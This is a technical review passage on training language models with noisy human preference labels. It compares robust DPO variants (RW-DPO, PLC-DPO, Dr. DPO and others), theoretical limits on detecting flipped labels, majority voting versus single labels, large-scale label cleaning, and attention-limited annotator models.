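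According to Cao and colleagues, Hölder-DPO's loss removes the influence of extreme outliers instead of only capping it, and does not need a known flip rate. Luo and colleagues say that the method can also locate wrong labels, and that its theory bounds how much outliers can affect the fit.

Dr. DPO trains for the worst case among plausible distortions of the data, and its theory bounds the worst-case risk. Luo and colleagues classify it as a global correction that treats every comparison alike, but Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, describe it as controlling the reliability of individual pairs. Dr. DPO can fail badly when errors are systematic. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, flipped labels according to the length of the answers, and Dr. DPO was less accurate than plain DPO when at least 20 per cent of the labels were wrong.

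FA-DPO uses logistic regression to estimate, from features of each pair, the probability that its label was flipped. Luo and colleagues note that these estimates are consistent only if this model of the flips is correct. The Bayesian weighting by Cao and colleagues, which they later published as *RE-PO*, instead uses an estimate of each annotator's reliability.

PLC-DPO gives every comparison three weights, for the possibilities that the label is right, reversed or close to a tie. The weights depend on a standardized margin z, which is the margin minus its running average, divided by its running standard deviation. A positive z favors "right", a negative z favors "reversed", and a z near zero allows more weight on "tie". Training then uses the weights to combine the DPO loss on the recorded label, the DPO loss on the reversed label and a loss that pulls the margin towards zero.

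Subtracting the average can make a label look suspicious just because it agrees with the model less than most labels do. Suppose the average margin is 1, the standard deviation is 1 and a label has a margin of 0.5. With PLC-DPO's default settings and equal starting weights for the three possibilities, "reversed" gets 70 per cent of the weight. Mixing with ordinary DPO reduces the reversed label's weight to 37 per cent, but the update still lowers the margin, even though the model and the annotator agree.

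Cho and colleagues do not prove a guarantee for PLC-DPO and leave its theory to future work. They also warn that its weights are training signals and not an audit of the labels.

### How much one label can reveal

A single label contains limited evidence about whether it is wrong, regardless of how a method treats suspicious labels. Luo and colleagues consider a detector that knows a pair's true margin d, which no real method does. If the label is equally likely to be reversed or left alone, the detector's best rule is to call it reversed whenever it favors the lower-scoring answer.

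This rule fails whenever the annotator's original choice was the lower-scoring answer. If nobody reversed that choice, the detector wrongly calls it reversed. If someone did, the recorded label favors the better answer and the detector misses the flip. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this original choice, and therefore of an error, is

1 / (1 + e^|d|).

| True margin | Probability of error | Expected errors in 20,000 comparisons |
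|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 5,379 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 2,384 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 360 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.9 |

To recover every flip among n comparisons, the margins must be of order log n, or about 10 for 20,000 comparisons. At that margin, people would choose the worse answer about once in 22,000 times. Luo and colleagues prove that margins slightly above log n are enough. They also prove that if a fixed share of the margins stays bounded, the chance of recovering every flip falls to zero as n grows. With 1,000 pairs at a margin of 4, even the ideal detector has less than one chance in 70 million of classifying every pair correctly.

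Rare flips are even harder to catch. If 10 per cent of labels are reversed, a label that contradicts the true scores is more likely to be reversed than genuine only when the margin between those scores is above log 9, or about 2.2. On closer pairs, the detector with the lowest error rate flags nothing. Repeated labels on the same pair can overcome this limit because each one adds evidence.

The limit applies to finding reversed labels, not to finding all labels that favor the worse answer, because anyone who knew the true scores could do the latter immediately. But training has to estimate those scores from the same labels, so a real detector is subject to the limit and also makes errors in estimating the margins.

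### A reliability weight for each comparison

RW-DPO gives each comparison a weight w between 0 and 1 and models the probability of the recorded label as

w·σ(m) + (1 − w)·σ(−m).

A weight of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of 1/2 makes the label uninformative, and a weight of 0 reverses it. If every comparison had a weight of 1 − ε, this would be the loss Wang and colleagues use for a single flip rate.

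Giving each label its own weight makes the model too flexible, because training could discard any label that contradicts the model's prediction by setting that label's weight to zero. Luo and colleagues therefore add a penalty on −log w. The penalty rises steeply as soon as a weight drops below 1, so labels that agree with the model's predictions, or contradict them only mildly, keep their full weight. It then levels off, so the penalty for a complete reversal is finite. In contrast, R3M's penalty on δ keeps rising at the same rate.

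Training alternates between the weights and the model:

1. Fit the model with ordinary DPO, giving every label a weight of 1.
2. Divide each label's margin by a robust measure of the spread of all margins. RW-DPO does not subtract the average, so a negative value still means that the model disagrees with the label.
3. Lower the weight of any label whose standardized margin is below −c, where c is a chosen cut. Stronger contradictions get lower weights.
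4. Train the model again with the new weights, then return to step 2.

The starting fit matters because reversing every label and replacing each w with 1 − w leaves the likelihood unchanged. Models of annotator competence have the same ambiguity. The penalty favors the solution with fewer reversals, and starting from DPO leads the algorithm toward the solution that treats most labels as correct.

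A second setting determines whether full reversal is possible. For the language-model test, Luo and colleagues chose a cut of 0.85 and a value of the second setting that rules out reversal. With these settings, a label that conflicts with the model's output by two units of spread gets a weight of about 0.64, and one that conflicts by four units gets about 0.55. No weight can fall below about 0.54. RW-DPO therefore reversed no labels in that test, although Luo and colleagues present exact reversal as one of its advantages over earlier methods.

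### What the consistency theorem assumes

Luo and colleagues prove that, as the number of comparisons grows, the estimated direction of preference approaches the true one and the average error of the weights approaches zero. The shares of missed flips and wrongly flagged clean labels also vanish. A fixed fraction of the labels can be wrong, and the flips can depend on the features of the items. The main assumptions are:

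- The margin is a weighted sum of a fixed number of known features.
- Every label is either fully reliable or reversed, with no intermediate cases.
- True margins grow faster than log n, and few pairs are close calls.
- The starting fit points in the right direction, with an error that shrinks to zero.
- The cut c also shrinks to zero.

The assumption that margins grow with the data is as unrealistic as R3M's assumption that the share of errors vanishes, because collecting more comparisons does not make people's preferences clearer. The theorem relies on this assumption to ensure that annotators rarely choose the worse answer honestly as the data grow, so a label favoring the worse answer becomes strong evidence of a flip.

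The assumption about the starting fit excludes some systematic errors. Suppose annotators reverse their labels exactly where the correct ranking disagrees with a ranking by length. Even if they reverse only a minority of labels, nearly all the recorded labels will match the ranking by length. DPO would learn that ranking, and RW-DPO would stay close to it. Random flips are less harmful. Luo and colleagues expect DPO to find the right direction despite random flips when features are symmetrically distributed, but they do not prove this for growing margins.

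The theorem also doesn't show that RW-DPO improves on the direction of its starting fit. The bound on the direction error grows at least 3.4-fold with each round of training, so the result holds only for a fixed number of rounds. The theorem covers only the direction, which determines which answer is better but not by how much. Estimating the margins requires comparisons between nearly equal answers, where flipped labels look just like ordinary variation in people's choices.

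The experiments used settings far from those in the theorem. With the constants in the proof, the theorem guarantees that some flips will be detected only if the cut is below about 0.027, but the smallest cut in the simulations was 0.25. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem describes the limit of small cuts. They add a separate result for some fixed cuts, but say that it does not cover their language-model settings either. Their language model is also non-linear and updates its weights in small batches, whereas the theorem assumes that the model is completely refitted in each round.

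### Simulations with known flips

Luo and colleagues first tested RW-DPO on simulated data with linear margins, and the table combines two of these tests. The error column gives the distance between the estimated and true parameters, relative to the size of the true parameters and averaged over rates of random label flipping from 10 to 40 per cent. The other columns come from a test in which labels could be flipped only on clear-cut pairs, with margins of at least 3.5. "Mean shift" adds a penalized term to each comparison, as R3M does.

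| Method | Relative error | Flips caught (%) | Clean labels flagged (%) | Flags that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.632 | – | – | – |
| rDPO | 0.406 | – | – | – |
| Likelihood with one flip rate | 0.385 | – | – | – |
| Discarding poorly fitting labels | 0.410 | 94 | 0.4 | 95 |
| Mean shift | 0.393 | 99 | 35 | 19 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.394 | 99 | 15 | 35 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 95 | 0.8 | 91 |
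| DPO on correct labels | 0.162 | – | – | – |

RW-DPO had the lowest error of any method that did not know the correct labels, and its flags were much more precise than PLC-DPO's. But discarding the labels that fit worst was about as good at finding clear-cut flips. A likelihood with a single flip rate had almost the same error as RW-DPO, both when flips were random and when they depended on a feature (0.530 versus 0.526 for RW-DPO in the latter case). In these simulations, judging each comparison separately made it possible to flag wrong labels but hardly improved the estimates.

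RW-DPO's gains over DPO under random flips were also mostly in the size of the margins. The average angle between the estimated and true directions was 0.383 radians for DPO and 0.378 for RW-DPO, so both ranked items about equally well. The difference was larger when flips depended on a skewed feature, with average angles of 0.591 radians for DPO and 0.566 for RW-DPO.

Wrong labels were harder to detect on closer pairs, as expected from the information limit. When labels could be flipped on pairs with margins as low as 1.5, RW-DPO flagged 70 per cent of the flipped labels, and 83 per cent of its flags were correct. With settings that allow more reversals, it reversed 27 per cent of these flipped labels, compared with 85 per cent when all flipped pairs had margins of at least 4.5. Luo and colleagues tuned the methods in the table using clean labels for a fifth of the comparisons, and a developer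 would rarely have such labels.

### Win rates on a language model

For their main test, Luo and colleagues followed the procedure of Cho and colleagues. They took 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference labels come from an AI system, and flipped up to 30 per cent of the labels at random. They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, for two complete passes through the data. RDPO and cDPO received the true flip rate. A separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, compared the trained models' answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a model trained with DPO on the original labels. The table gives the win rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

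| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

DPO got steadily worse as the flip rate rose, and rDPO recovered only part of the loss. RW-DPO and PLC-DPO stayed at about 54 per cent, so at first sight they appear to have corrected nearly all the flips.

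However, Luo and colleagues knew which labels they had flipped, so they could also check RW-DPO's flags directly.

| Flip rate | Labels flagged (%) | Flips caught (%) | Clean labels flagged (%) | Flags that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.8 | 30.8 | 10.8 | 24 |
| 20% | 15.2 | 30.7 | 11.4 | 40 |
| 30% | 17.9 | 29.6 | 12.9 | 50 |

The flags were better than chance but missed about 70 per cent of the flipped labels. At a flip rate of 30 per cent, removing every flagged label would only lower the rate to about 26 per cent. Judging by DPO's results at 20 and 30 per cent, that reduction would raise its win rate by about three points, but RW-DPO led DPO by more than 20 points at the 30 per cent flip rate. RW-DPO may have caught the most harmful flips, but the rest of the gain probably has another cause.

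PLC-DPO is an even clearer case. Luo and colleagues measured how much weight it placed on the reversed label of each pair. Flipped pairs received 10, 20 and 30 per cent of this weight at the three flip rates, exactly what they would receive if PLC-DPO spread its corrections at random. The corresponding shares for RW-DPO were 26, 43 and 51 per cent, yet the two methods had almost identical win rates.

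This comparison may be somewhat unfair to PLC-DPO. Luo and colleagues used the weights RW-DPO assigned during its second epoch, but recalculated PLC-DPO's weights from the final model. That model had already trained on every flipped label twice, and a model's predictions contradict a wrong label less once it has partly learned that label.

Cho and colleagues' own tests of how well PLC-DPO identifies flipped labels gave mixed results. They report the probability that a flipped pair gets a higher "reversed" weight than an unflipped one, which would be 0.5 for random guessing. It was 0.73 in one test with 20 per cent of labels flipped. In another test, which they describe as flipping hard pairs, it was 0.49 at the same flip rate. At a flip rate of 5 per cent it was 0.29, meaning that unflipped pairs tended to get a higher "reversed" weight than flipped ones.

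### Other reasons for a high win rate

Both methods beat DPO even when Luo and colleagues flipped no labels. This may be because UltraFeedback already contains wrong labels and the methods correct some of them, but a better result on the original data is not enough to show this, because a method can have other advantages. *ROPO* attributes a 16-point lead over DPO on summaries without artificial noise to correcting existing label errors, but the method also trains on additional answers. Bukharin and colleagues reason in a similar way about R3M.

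The judge's preferences are another possible explanation. Cho and colleagues found that the judge, Skywork-Reward-V2, disagreed with UltraFeedback's labels on 22.9 per cent of 8,000 pairs, and that PLC-DPO's "reversed" weight predicted these disagreements fairly well. PLC-DPO may have identified real labelling errors, or it may have moved the model towards answers that this judge prefers.

PLC-DPO's advantage over DPO was smaller under a different judge. When Cho and colleagues trained a larger Qwen model without added flips, PLC-DPO beat DPO on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark 76.9 per cent of the time with Skywork-Reward-V2 as the judge, but 61.3 per cent of the time with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6.

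The methods may also have changed how far the model moved from the reference model during training. After one epoch on the original labels, DPO's win rate against its own two-epoch version was 37.8 per cent, so DPO was still improving. RW-DPO had already reached 48.8 per cent. Luo and colleagues note that reducing the weight of contradicted labels makes the margins larger at the next fit, which could have the same effect as training for longer. They gave all methods the same number of epochs but did not compare models that had moved equally far.

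After one epoch, the methods also lacked their apparent immunity to flips. RW-DPO's win rate against the same two-epoch DPO model fell from 48.8 per cent without added flips to 31.6 per cent with 30 per cent of labels flipped, and PLC-DPO's fell from 48.5 to 32.6 per cent. Luo and colleagues argue that the methods need a well-trained model before they can detect suspicious labels. RW-DPO's flags did become more precise in the second epoch, but at most half of them were correct.

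The results look very different when measured by accuracy on unseen pairs with unflipped labels rather than by win rate. The table shows this accuracy, in per cent, after two epochs.

| Method | No added flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 66.7 | 65.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
| cDPO | – | 65.6 | 66.0 | 66.9 |
| rDPO | – | 65.3 | 64.2 | 64.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 64.0 | 63.6 | 62.7 | 61.0 |
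| RW-DPO | 65.1 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 61.2 |

As the flip rate rose to 30 per cent, RW-DPO's accuracy fell by almost four points while its win rate rose by more than two. DPO's accuracy fell by 1.4 points and its win rate by 15.5. At that flip rate, cDPO had the highest accuracy and the lowest win rate. Random flips apparently did little damage to how DPO ranked answers, so smaller margins could explain much of the drop in its win rate.

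Accuracy is also an imperfect measure, because it treats UltraFeedback's original labels as correct. A method that corrected real errors in those labels would not score higher for it. But the injected flips are definitely errors, and a method that removed most of them should not become less accurate as more are added.

Other experiments offer better evidence that PLC-DPO helps when labels are wrong. Cho and colleagues compared it with DPO on two datasets. With the original labels, PLC-DPO had almost no advantage, with win rates of 50.0 and 50.9 per cent. When they flipped 30 per cent of the labels before training, its win rates rose to 72.3 and 69.5 per cent. ROPO did about as well, at 69.3 and 68.7 per cent. PLC-DPO and ROPO therefore tolerated random flips better than DPO did, but this does not show that either method finds the flipped labels, since anything that stops training from shrinking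 the margins could have a similar effect.

Some methods improve results under noise without trying to identify wrong labels. Cho, Kim and Kim give less weight to pairs whose margins would fall sharply after a small change to the model. They claim no general guarantee of robustness, but their method gave more accurate scores than the alternatives they tested under both random and length-based flips. On Mistral-7B, it beat SimPO, a version of DPO without a reference model, by 3.6 points on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark with the original labels and by 2.7 points with 20 per cent of them flipped. Most of that lead therefore cannot come from handling the added flips.

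To help separate these explanations, researchers could shuffle the weights from RW-DPO or PLC-DPO among the comparisons and train again as a control. If the win rate stayed the same, the gain would not depend on which labels received low weights.

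## Collecting several labels per pair and cleaning them

A single label gives little evidence of whether it is wrong, so one remedy is to ask several people about the same pair and keep the majority's answer. The same money could instead buy single labels on several different pairs. The better choice depends on what a new pair costs and on whether the training method models the labeling errors correctly.

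### Three labels on one pair or one on each of three

If annotators err independently with a flip rate of 0.2, the majority vote of three annotators is wrong when at least two err, which has probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4 per cent. With five annotators, the probability falls to 5.8 per cent.

In the error bounds for corrected losses, a label with flip rate ε is equivalent to roughly (1 − 2ε)² of a clean label. The table applies this measure to a fixed total of N labels.

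| Labels per pair | Error rate of the majority | Value of each majority label | Value of the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.36 | 0.36N |
| 3 | 10.4% | 0.63 | 0.21N |
| 5 | 5.8% | 0.78 | 0.16N |

By this measure, majorities of three yield only 58 per cent of the value of single labels on the same budget. Most of the loss comes from covering fewer pairs. The vote itself loses little, since keeping the three labels separate and trusting a 3–0 split more than a 2–1 split would raise the value only from 0.21N to 0.22N.

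The comparison leaves out the cost of new pairs, but a developer may have to pay for them, for example by having an expert write two answers. If a new pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label, taking the majority of three labels per pair is the better use of money.

### What a vote discards

The calculation so far assumes that every careful annotator would give the same answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model, careful annotators can disagree, and a majority vote discards how their labels split, which indicates the size of the margin. When the true margin is near zero, a majority vote of three keeps 75 per cent of the information about the margin in the three labels. At a true margin of 2, it keeps 37 per cent, barely more than a single label gives.

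*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyzes this loss for two-class labels, with n items and m labels on each. The probability of a label depends on a weighted sum of the item's features. When m is large, only items whose sum is within about 1/√m of zero have an uncertain majority. The others get the same majority nearly every time, so their majority labels no longer show how strongly people favor one class.

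The table shows how the variance of the estimated weights' direction changes with m, ignoring constants. The direction determines which class the model predicts. The last two rows restate the results for a fixed total of N labels, so n = N/m.

| Setting | Separate labels | Majority votes |
|---|---|---|
| Right noise model, n items | 1/(nm) | 1/(n√m) |
| Wrong noise model, n items | 1/n | 1/(n√m) |
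| Right noise model, N labels in total | 1/N | √m/N |
| Wrong noise model, N labels in total | m/N | √m/N |

A wrong noise model here means a wrong link between the weighted sum and the label's probability, as when a developer fits the ordinary logistic loss to randomly flipped labels. If the model is wrong and the items are fixed, extra labels help only when the developer combines them by voting. However, voting never beats single labels on more items in this table when the budget is fixed. With 16 labels per item, the variance from voting is about four times the variance from single labels.

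These theorems concern ordinary class labels, but they carry over to preference labels when scores are weighted sums of known features. Each pair becomes an item whose features are the differences between the two answers' features, and the Bradley–Terry model becomes the logistic model that Cheng and colleagues study. The differences must follow a normal distribution or meet a similar condition, and no annotator may tend to choose the lower-scoring answer. The theorems do not cover the same-or-different models in this report, because the probability of a match is not a function of a single weighted sum of features.

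Voting also inflates the margins. If 80 per cent of people prefer A to B, the margin is 1.39. A majority of five people would prefer A 94 per cent of the time, which implies a margin of 2.79. Cheng and colleagues prove that the inflation grows as √m, where m is the number of labels per pair, and that a developer cannot recover the true size of the weights from voted labels alone without knowing m and the link function. This matters for DPO because the margins determine how far the language model moves. Many datasets publish only the consensus label, so their users cannot fix the problem later.

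Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, compare error bounds for keeping an item's K labels separate and for combining them by vote. They conclude that separate labels are better when flip rates are high or when there are few labels per item, and report that their experiments agree. Their formulas support the first condition, because voting removes few errors when the flip rate is close to one half. The second condition is doubtful, because at 95 per cent confidence the formulas give voting the lower bound whenever each item has fewer than 27 labels. These are also upper bounds on the error, so the approach with the lower bound may not have the lower error.

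### When raw labels lead to the wrong ranking

A wrong noise model can make training converge to the wrong answer, as well as increase the variance. When it does, voting over several labels per pair can help in a way that labeling more pairs once each cannot.

Suppose a reward model has to give one score to each of three styles of answer, A, B and C. People prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent and B to C 90 per cent. A wins a majority against both of the others, but no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three percentages. Scores that fit A against B and B against C imply that A should beat C 93 per cent of the time, not 60.

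When every style is compared with every other equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks them by average win rate. The table shows what happens when the developer replaces each pair's raw labels with the majority label.

| Labels per pair | A beats B, and A beats C | B beats C | Average win rate of A | Average win rate of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 65.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 97.2% | 64.8% | 66.2% |
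| 5 | 68.3% | 99.1% | 68.3% | 65.4% |

A fit to the raw labels ranks B first, however many labels the developer collects. Fitting to the majority of three labels per pair still ranks B first, but fitting to the majority of five ranks A first. The ranking changes because the strong preference for B over C dominates the raw fit, while majority voting pushes all three preferences towards certainty and so makes their strengths more equal.

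Cheng and Duchi (2025), in *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, prove that this can happen much more generally. For two-class labels and linear models, they construct data on which a linear rule makes the best possible predictions, yet the rule fitted to unlimited raw labels points almost at right angles to it. Their main theorem for restricted models then shows that, as the number of labels per item grows, the error of the model fitted to majority labels approaches the lowest achievable. The theorem requires the following:

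- At least one model in the chosen family predicts the most probable label for every item, and no item has a tie for the most probable label.
- Multiplying a model's scores by any positive number gives another model in the family.
- The labels on an item are independent draws from the same distribution.
- The loss approaches zero as the model becomes more confident in the recorded label, and it would lead to the best predictions if the model could be any function. The logistic loss meets both conditions.

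With enough votes per pair, nearly every recorded label is the more popular one. A model that orders every pair correctly can then bring its loss close to zero by scaling up its scores. A model that orders a pair incorrectly has a loss of at least 0.69 on that pair, so it can no longer achieve a lower total loss by matching the probabilities of the other pairs more closely.

The proof is for class labels, but a preference label is a two-class label on a pair. A reward model with a linear final layer can scale its scores freely, so the theorem applies if some setting of the model agrees with the majority on every pair. This condition fails if majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no scores can match a cycle. The theorem also applies to triplet labels if the map can expand without limit, since enlarging it scales every margin. It does not apply to the membership vectors used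 for image clustering, because their match probabilities cannot be scaled in this way.

The right answer in this theorem is the majority's choice on each pair. In the example, this standard ranks A first even though B has the higher average win rate. A developer who cares about how often users are satisfied might reasonably choose B. Majority voting also cannot remove mistakes that most annotators share.

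The theorem doesn't specify how many labels per item are enough. For completely flexible models, Cheng and Duchi give a bound that links excess error to excess loss, but it applies only when the excess error is above a threshold. For one common loss, with no assumption about how clear-cut the items are, the threshold falls below 100 percentage points only with more than 118 labels per item, and getting it below 10 points takes about 11,800. They describe such bounds as conservative and name results for a finite number of labels as a priority for future work.

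Cheng and Duchi do have one such result for ranking k items from comparisons. Their ranking rule splits one point per item among the items that beat it, in proportion to how often each did so. In the example, A gets 1.26 points, B 1.10 and C 0.64. They prove that, with three or more items, no convex loss on single comparisons recovers this ranking for every pattern of preferences. A simple squared loss does recover it if the developer first combines at least k comparisons for each prompt into estimated points. These comparisons can involve different pairs of answers, so combining them is not the same as collecting several labels for one pair.

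### Cleaning 40 million preference pairs

Another option is to spend more effort on each label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large project of this kind, which cleaned 40 million public preference pairs to train reward models. Over 99 per cent of the pairs contained text written by language models.

The work had two stages:

1. A team of fewer than 20 annotators checked a small part of the pool. For each pair, language models first suggested what a good answer should contain and how to judge it. Annotators had to look up facts with a search engine and have code run, but they made the final decision themselves. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the checked ones as examples. Over eight rounds, the team looked for more pairs like those the current reward model got wrong.
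2. Two reward models checked the rest of the pool automatically. One had learned only from the human-checked labels, and the other was the best model from the first stage. A pair stayed in the dataset if its label agreed with the human-trained model and with either the other reward model or the language models.

The process kept 26 million pairs and rejected 14 million. Liu and colleagues then reversed labels in the rejected set and trained another model on the kept and reversed pairs. It averaged 88.6 on seven benchmarks, compared with 85.8 for the model trained only on the kept pairs.

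Human checkers agreed with 86 per cent of the kept labels they sampled and 92 per cent of the reversed ones. At these rates, they would reject about 41 per cent of the original labels across all 40 million pairs, and about 12 per cent of the cleaned labels. These figures do not estimate how often human annotators err, because most of the pool was machine-made. Liu and colleagues warn that not every rejected pair was wrong, and that they did not check the reversed set thoroughly.

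Their ablation, which removes parts of the process to see what each contributes, used an earlier pool of 16 million pairs. The table gives average benchmark scores after eight rounds of the first stage. Training on the original labels gave an average score of 72.2.

| Training data | With human-checked labels as a guide | With automatic checks only |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that passed the checks | 79.0 | 74.2 |
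| The same pairs plus rejected ones with reversed labels | 83.0 | 74.5 |

Reversing labels improved results by four points when human judgements guided it, but barely helped otherwise. This is consistent with RW-DPO and PLC-DPO having had difficulty finding flipped labels from the trained model's own scores. The reversed pairs also enlarged the dataset, so part of the four-point gain could come from extra data, although adding 12 million uncleaned pairs had barely helped.

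The quality of the human checking mattered too. The score rose from 71.0 to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had the suggested criteria, and to 74.2 when they also had search engines and other tools. Each test used a different set of pairs, and these sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before the checking, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance.

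No theorem covers this process. The filter keeps labels that match its reward models' predictions, so it can preserve any mistake those models have learned. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their detailed guidelines may also exclude minority preferences. The benchmarks might not reveal this, since they mostly test pairs with a clearly preferred answer.

### Estimating the flip rate from agreement

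Repeated labels are also useful for measuring the flip rate that corrected losses need. If two annotators err independently at the same flip rate ε and agree on a share a of pairs, the product rule for reliabilities that Bonald and Combes use becomes

2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε)².

An agreement rate of 68 per cent makes the left-hand side 0.36, so ε is 0.2. The left-hand side is also the fraction of a clean label that one noisy label is worth, so two annotators' agreement rate gives that value directly.

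Labelling only some of the pairs twice is a compromise between repeating labels and covering more pairs. Two labels on each of 1,000 pairs would be enough to estimate a flip rate of 0.2 to within about 2.4 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence. The developer could spend the rest of the budget on single labels and use the estimate in a corrected loss.

Bucarelli, Purificato and colleagues, in *When Annotators Disagree*, extend the idea to ordinary labels with several classes. They record how often one annotator chooses class i while another chooses class j, and calculate the confusion matrix by taking a matrix square root. They also prove error bounds that depend on this estimated matrix instead of an unknown true one. Their method assumes that:

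- annotators err independently and share one confusion matrix;
- the matrix is symmetric, and annotators are right more than half the time on every class;
- the share of each class is known, and classes that annotators confuse are equally common.

Preference labels meet the conditions on symmetry and class shares if the two answers appear in random order, because "first" and "second" are then equally likely to be correct. But flips and honest variation both reduce agreement, so agreement alone cannot be used to separate them. On pairs with a margin of 1 and no flips, two people agree 61 per cent of the time, and the formula gives a flip rate of 0.27. The estimate is therefore an upper limit on the flip rate if errors are independent and equally common on all pairs, but shared mistakes can make it too low. The loss proposed by Wang and colleagues needs only an upper limit, but their proof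 assumes there is none of the honest variation that makes the estimate too high.

Same-or-different labels can have two flip rates, one for true matches and one for non-matches. The method of Bucarelli and colleagues does not allow for this, and one agreement rate cannot determine both flip rates. But if the share of true matches is known, both can be calculated from how often annotators answer "same" and how often two annotators both answer "same" for one pair. This calculation still assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on all pairs of the same type.

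## Annotator errors that depend on what is being compared

Agreement between annotators can be used to estimate a flip rate only if mistakes are equally likely on every pair, which is rarely true of long answers. An incoherent answer is easy to spot, but it takes time and knowledge to notice that a fluent answer relies on an invented statistic. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing models such errors by letting attention vary from pair to pair.

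The model works with log-odds. If people choose an answer with probability p, its log-odds are log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at 50 per cent and 2 at 88 per cent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds equal the margin. Xing replaces the margin with

log-odds = η + βΔ.

Here Δ is the true margin, the difference in score that a person would find after considering everything relevant. β is the attention the pair receives and is unrelated to DPO's β. When β = 0, the true margin has no effect on the vote. The default η pushes people towards one answer regardless of its merit, perhaps because the answer comes first, sounds confident or has a familiar format. Like β, annotator competence multiplies the margin, but it stays the same for all of a person's comparisons.

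The formula comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the effort of gathering information. When gathering information takes a lot of effort, β is small. Xing treats the formula as a simplified model motivated by the theory, because the theory implies it exactly only in a special case.

### Close answers and hidden flaws

A vote near 50–50 can mean that two answers are about equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that few people notice. The table gives an example of each, and a third case in which the flawed answer also sounds more confident.

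| Pair | True margin | Attention | Default | Votes for the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close answers | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 52% |
| Hidden flaw | 2 | 0.05 | 0 | 52% |
| Hidden flaw, confident tone | 2 | 0.05 | −1 | 29% |

A Bradley–Terry fit gives the first two pairs the same margin of 0.1. That is correct for the first pair but far too small for the second, where 88 per cent of people would choose the better answer if their attention were 1. On the third pair, collecting more votes only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Xing argues that hidden flaws matter most in training language models, because the most harmful mistakes are often subtle.

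### When no scores fit the votes

Scores can reproduce a set of votes exactly only if the log-odds add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. For three answers, the scores cancel out:

(r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0.

Xing proves that the converse also holds. If every cycle adds up to zero, there are scores that fit all the votes.

Uneven attention usually breaks this condition. In Xing's main example, A has a true score of 2, B has 1 and C has 0, and there are no defaults. People easily notice the difference between B and C but pay little attention to the other two differences. The table uses one of the scales Xing considers. Its last column gives the margins from a Bradley–Terry fit to unlimited votes, spread equally over the three pairs.

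| Comparison | True margin | Attention | Log-odds | Votes for the better answer | Fitted margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A with B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% | −0.12 |
| A with C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0.98 |
| B with C | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 88% | 1.11 |

Going from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0 instead of zero. The fit ranks B above A because B's easy win over C raises its score too far, even though A is the best answer and the majority is right on every pair.

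As in the earlier example of three answer styles, fitting to the majority vote of five labels per pair would rank A first. But voting cannot correct for a default strong enough to reverse the majority.

The fitted ranking also depends on which pairs the developer collects. Xing proves that when votes are near 50–50, the Bradley–Terry fit is approximately a least-squares fit to the log-odds, with each pair weighted by how often it appears. In the example, halving the number of comparisons between B and C puts A first, even though nobody's opinion has changed.

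Some distortions leave the log-odds around every cycle summing to zero. If annotators give all pairs the same attention, all scores are scaled by the same factor and the ranking doesn't change. But if a confident tone adds a fixed bonus to an answer's log-odds in every comparison, the bonus acts as part of the answer's score. The Bradley–Terry model then fits perfectly and the reward model learns to favor confidence, so the votes can pass the cycle test and still give the wrong ranking.

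### Why the votes cannot separate the causes

A more flexible model might seem able to estimate scores, attention and defaults together. Xing proves that votes alone are not enough for this. For any choice of scores and attention, setting each pair's default to

η = log-odds − β × (difference in score)

reproduces the votes exactly. In the three-item example, take the reversed scores of 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, with an attention of 1 everywhere. Defaults of 1.4, 2.4 and 3.0 then give the same 60, 60 and 88 per cent. No estimator can tell the two explanations apart, however many votes it receives. A prior belief about the scores would favour one of them, but the votes would play no part in that choice.

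If there are no defaults, the majority on a pair shows which answer is better but not by how much, because A's score could be 100 instead of 2 if annotators were correspondingly less attentive to comparisons involving A.

The proof lets attention and the default vary freely from pair to pair. Showing the two answers in random order removes some of this freedom, because any preference for the first position then cancels out on average. Methods that assume one flip rate for all labels, or one competence for each annotator, impose much stronger restrictions. Votes can be used to reject such an assumption but not to confirm it.

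### What low attention costs in labels

Even when attention is known and there are no defaults, low attention makes labels less informative. Suppose the true margin is either δ or −δ, and a developer wants to find out which with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. Xing shows that the number of labels must be at least

3.24 / (β²δ²).

For the hidden flaw in the first table, with δ = 2 and β = 0.05, this is 324 labels, but a simple majority vote would need about 1,080. With an attention of 1, a majority vote over three labels would be enough.

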